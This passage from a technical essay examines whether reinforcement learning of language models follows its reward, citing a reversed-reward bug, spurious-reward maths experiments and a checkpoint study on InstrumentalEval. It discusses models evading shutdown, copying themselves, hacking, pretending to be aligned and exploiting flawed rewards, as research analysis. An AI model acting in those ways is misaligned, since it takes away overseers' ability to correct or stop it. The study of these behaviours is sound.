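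Some developers omit the penalty. The best policy then depends only on the reward, and the starting model affects the result only through the outputs it samples and how quickly training changes its behavior.

### Following a reversed reward

A coding error produced an early example of a language model following its reward. Ziegler and colleagues were training a model to write positive text when a change to their code reversed the sign of the reward. They write that this alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty for departing from the original language model. The model therefore kept writing natural language while it was optimized for negative sentiment. Because the researchers had told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening of the story. The researchers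 were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

Reversing a reward's sign is close to permuting it. Both the reversal and the permutation that swaps the best response's reward with the worst one's, the second-best's with the second-worst's, and so on, put the responses in the opposite order. Only the gaps between rewards may differ. The starting model presumably seldom continued innocent stories with explicit text, so the reversed reward seems to have overcome a strong tendency. Still, this was one accident, and people were apparently rating new samples during training, since Ziegler and colleagues suggest that any rater should have been able to stop the training. New ratings give the model more guidance than a fixed reward would.

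Ziegler and colleagues also varied the reward in their planned experiments. Starting from the same type of model, they trained one model to write happy continuations and another to write vividly descriptive ones, each from 5,000 human comparisons. Judges preferred the happy model to the original in 88 per cent of cases and the descriptive model in 86 per cent. The paper does not report how descriptive the happy model's continuations were or how happy the descriptive model's were, and a retargeting test would require both. A general improvement in the writing could account for part of both results.

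They adjusted β to hold the divergence near 10 nats for the happy model and 6 for the descriptive one (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms). Divergences of this size allow large changes. Making a kind of continuation certain requires a divergence of at least log(1/p) nats, where p is its probability under the starting model. Ten nats are therefore enough to make certain a kind of continuation that the starting model writes once in 22,000 attempts, and six are enough for one that it writes once in 400.

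The same paper's summarisation experiments show how much the starting model can matter. Ziegler and colleagues trained one summariser by reinforcement learning from the original GPT-2, and another from a GPT-2 that had first learned from human-written summaries. Both used 60,000 human labels collected under the same instructions, but the rewards were not identical, because each summariser had its own reward network, trained partly on its own samples. The first summariser copied whole sentences from the source 71 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 per cent for news articles, while the second did so only 6 and 30 per cent of the time. If A is copying and B is paraphrasing, changing the starting model moved the result of training from A to B.

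More recent work deliberately alters the training signal, often to test how much error a method can tolerate. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) randomly reversed some of the preferences used in DPO. DPO learns directly from pairs of responses, without reinforcement learning, but aims at the same penalised optimum. With 10 per cent of the preferences reversed, the DPO model beat one trained on clean preferences in 45.9 per cent of comparisons. With 30 per cent reversed, it won 34.5 per cent. The paper's method, which gives less weight to suspect pairs, won between 53 and 55 per cent at every rate of reversal.

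So the signal matters in DPO, but the experiment does not test whether it can redirect the model. When 30 per cent of preferences are reversed at random, most remain unchanged, so even a perfectly retargetable process should still follow the original preferences. Reversing all of them would be a much better test. No one appears to have run the full test, which permutes the rewards and counts the flips, on language models either.

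### Gains from random and wrong rewards

A much-discussed experiment from 2025 found that the reward made surprisingly little difference. It used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer, for instance by comparing it with the known solution to a maths problem. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model from Alibaba with seven billion weights, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. The paper's first version gives the gain for each kind of reward:

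| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| the correct answer | 29.1 |
| the answer that the model itself gave most often | 27.1 |
| the correct answer, with a single training problem | 26.0 |
| an incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| nothing in particular (assigned at random) | 21.4 |
| the right format | 13.8 |

The random reward isolates the effect of the algorithm. Every answer has the same expected reward, so perfect training on the penalised objective would leave the starting model unchanged. The 21.4-point gain must therefore come from something other than information in the reward.

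Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping in GRPO, the training algorithm they used. GRPO samples several answers to each question and reinforces those with above-average rewards. To keep the steps small, it stops pushing the probability of a token (a word or part of a word) once that probability has changed by more than a set proportion. If the limit is 20 per cent, pushes on a token with a probability of 0.1 stop at 0.12 on the way up and 0.08 on the way down, so random pushes roughly cancel. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the upper limit would be 1.08, but a probability cannot exceed 1, so clipping restrains only the downward pushes. Random rewards therefore tend to make likely tokens more likely.

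Qwen2.5-Math often reasoned by writing computer code without running it. Spurious rewards raised the frequency of this behaviour from 65 per cent to over 90 per cent. Shao and colleagues found that such rewards often failed to help models from the Llama3 and OLMo2 families.

The row for incorrect answers bears most directly on retargetability. Let A be an increase in accuracy and B a decrease. If training follows the reward, moving the reward from correct answers to incorrect ones should turn A into B, but accuracy rose both times. Two qualifications apply to this failure to flip the outcome. The model may have learned some of the wrong answers it was rewarded for, which MATH-500 might not show because it tests other problems. Also, rewarding one chosen wrong answer per problem is not an exact permutation if, for example, the starting model almost never gives that answer and so almost never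 earns the reward.

Other researchers have disputed the explanation, and some the size of the gains. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting accuracies reported in several papers with official or standardised evaluations, and their list of discrepancies includes *Spurious Rewards*. If an evaluation understates what the model could do before training, some of the apparent gain may come from learning to answer in the expected form. The gain of 13.8 points from rewarding format alone makes this at least plausible.

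A second objection is that Qwen may have seen the test problems in training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that this data contamination makes such results unreliable. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, reports that when shown the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6 per cent of the problems, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The gains from random rewards also largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer maths competition. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) suggests that spurious rewards lead Qwen2.5 to retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

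If contamination is the explanation, the failed flip is weaker evidence than it seemed. Accuracy on memorised problems may rise under almost any reward, while accuracy on new problems still depends on rewarding correct answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* includes an inverted reward that gives 0 to correct answers and 1 to incorrect ones. If we treat "correct" and "incorrect" as the two outcomes, this is the swap that the definition requires. But a flip requires accuracy on clean problems to fall under the inverted reward, not just to show no stable gain.

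Contamination doesn't explain everything, though. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) accepts that Qwen2.5-Math may have learned from problems close to the MATH test set, but points out that the paper's training data are not among the model's listed sources. It argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are. *Checking the Checkers* describes a third position, that the clipping bias is too small to matter and that stronger models can gain from random rewards regardless of model family.

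*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) provides evidence that the effect extends beyond Qwen. In its experiment, an OLMo-2 checkpoint that initially answered 20.5 per cent of held-out questions correctly was trained on "questions" made of random tokens, with rewards decided by coin toss. When each question came with an instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, accuracy rose to as much as 68.5 per cent after 500 steps. Random tokens without the instruction produced a sharply different result. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. Because the training questions contained nothing to memorise and the rewards contained no information, the improvement must have come from habits that the instruction brought out.

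These experiments show that a strong starting habit can produce much the same score under very different rewards, but they do not establish that language-model training ignores its reward. Whether this happens depends on the model. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Llama-3.1-8B did not learn to exploit a flawed reward even after researchers primed it to do so, whereas Qwen models of similar size did. The same algorithm may therefore be retargetable with Qwen and not with Llama, or the reverse.

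### Solutions the base model already samples

Random rewards seem to bring out abilities the model already has. Correct rewards may do much the same, according to *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The paper compares models before and after RLVR using pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 therefore measures how often the model's answers are correct, while pass@256 measures how many problems it can solve at least once in 256 tries.

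The maths experiments tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and Llama-3.1-8B on six benchmarks, including GSM8K, MATH500 and AIME24. The trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models caught up and overtook them as k grew to tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about 9 per cent at k = 128. Code generation and problems with images gave similar results. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 steadily fell.

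A base model could reach a correct number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved. On GSM8K, 24 of 25 such problems had at least one sound chain of reasoning. The base model could also solve almost all the AIME24 problems that the trained model could. On the two AIME24 problems they checked, the trained model's answers were among those the base model was already likely to write. They conclude that current RLVR makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already reach and does not teach it new ones.

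If that were true in general, it would limit n, the number of alternatives that permutations could redirect training to. A permutation that moved the reward to an answer the base model practically never gives would have a flip rate of zero, like a reward in a room that DQN never entered. But it would still allow a lot of retargeting among the answers the base model does give, and the theorem does not require the trained model to do anything the base model could never do. Suppose the base model gives a certain answer once in 256 attempts. Making that answer more likely than all the others together is a flip in the theorem's sense, and with a reward gap of 1 the penalised optimum does this at any β below 0.18.

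The falling pass@256 is a different concern, because training on one reward makes some answers too rare to sample, and further training on a reward for those answers would then have little to reinforce. Yue and colleagues mostly trained without a KL penalty. Adding one with a coefficient of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. This is odd, because the penalty is supposed to keep the model near its starting point, where its answers are more varied. According to GX-Chen and colleagues' analysis, such a small coefficient permits a very concentrated policy, but this does not explain why adding the penalty lowered pass@128.

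Researchers disagree about how far the limit applies. The choice among six algorithms made little difference to the results, but learning from a stronger model's written reasoning did extend the range of problems a model could solve. Yue and colleagues suggest that longer training, better exploration or repeated interaction with an environment might also extend it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes the limit in its title, claiming that training on a curriculum can go beyond the base model.

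A curriculum could help a model learn solutions it rarely finds at first. Suppose a solution needs two steps and the base model gets each right once in a thousand attempts, so it gets both right once in a million. If easier problems first teach it to get one step right half the time, it will find the whole solution once in two thousand attempts, and the reward can then reinforce that solution. A permuted reward would come with no such curriculum unless someone designed one. Pass@256 measured before training is therefore not a permanent limit, but a curriculum that can extend it for one reward may not do so for permutations of that reward.

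### Sixteen checkpoints on one reward path

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) uses a measure more closely related to power-seeking than accuracy in maths is. It studies OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers released many of its training checkpoints. The model was tested on InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 tasks about behaviours such as evading shutdown, copying itself, hacking computers and pretending to be aligned. GPT-4o judged whether each response contained reasoning of this kind.

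| Stage of training | Responses judged instrumental (per cent) |
|---|---|
| after supervised fine-tuning | 25.0 |
| after DPO | 38.2 |
| RLVR, steps 50 to 175 | 34.2 to 40.8 |
| RLVR, step 200 | 46.1 |
| RLVR, step 800 | 22.4 |
| RLVR, final | 11.8 |

Alparslan and colleagues describe an early rise followed by a decline, and the decline is better supported. Between supervised fine-tuning and the final model, 13 tasks changed from instrumental to not instrumental and 3 changed the other way. A split this uneven would occur by chance about 2 per cent of the time. The paper's abstract and body give slightly different p-values for the corresponding tests on the scores, but all are below 0.05. The figure for a 32-billion-weight version also fell, from 35.5 to 22.4 per cent.

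The early rise is less certain. Most of it came during DPO, before RLVR began. The rate then stayed close to its DPO level except at step 200, where six more tasks counted as instrumental than after DPO. At that checkpoint, labels from GPT-4o and a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, matched on only 55 per cent of responses, compared with 88 per cent for the final model. Much of the peak may therefore come from responses that were hard to classify.

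Alparslan and colleagues also tested whether harmful-sounding prompts explained the pattern. This framing accounted for about 15 per cent of the variation in scores, and removing its linear effect left the difference between the first and last checkpoints unchanged. But they limited every response to 1,024 tokens. If later checkpoints produced longer reasoning, more of their responses may have hit the limit before reaching a plan or an answer, which could lower the rate without any change in the model's tendencies.

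The study is evidence against the idea that more reinforcement learning always makes a language model more inclined to seek power. But the experiment did not permute a reward, so it does not show what would have happened if the same model had trained for as long on a permuted one. Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLVR differ in data, objective and algorithm, and each stage started from the model produced by the one before. The RLVR checkpoints differ mainly in the amount of training.

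RLVR rewards correct solutions to tasks such as maths and coding problems, where shutdown seldom comes up. Permuting the reward would affect a model's answers about shutdown mainly through how the network generalises, as with an off switch added after training. If permuting the reward flipped the model's answers in maths, that would therefore be poor evidence that it would also flip them on InstrumentalEval.

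### What one deployed model can show

The behavior of a current model neither confirms nor refutes the power-seeking theorems, though people often cite it as evidence. Whether the model tries to avoid shutdown in a test or complies, its behavior shows the result of training under one reward, while the theorems compare results under that reward with results under its permutations.

If a process satisfies the theorem with n = 4, up to a fifth of the rewards in an orbit that favour either side may still favour A. If the developer's reward is one of those, the model accepts shutdown and the theorem still holds. A model that resists shutdown could have come from a process that would have redirected it under another reward, one that produces resistance under every reward, or one that produces resistance only under this reward. Even an accurate account of the model's motives would not distinguish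 these processes, because it would describe only the one network that training produced.

Testing more deployed models adds little, because their rewards are not a random sample from an orbit. Developers choose rewards for helpful, correct and acceptable answers, and many begin by training on similar text. They also test their models before release and may retrain one that behaves badly. A hundred such models might all accept shutdown because their developers selected for it, which would be very little evidence about how models trained with other rewards would behave.

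Researchers could test the flip condition directly on an open model. They could write a text game with five endings, one of which is shutdown, measure how often the starting model reaches each, and use those frequencies to calculate the β at which the best policy should stop following the reward. In the example with probabilities of 0.96 and 0.01, this happens at about 0.22. They could then train from the same model under all five placements of the reward, with several seeds, once at β = 0.2 and once at β = 0.25. Four flips at the first setting and none at the second would match the calculation. If the flips also failed to occur at β = 0.2, the problem would be in training, most likely because the model had too rarely sampled the endings that now carried the reward.
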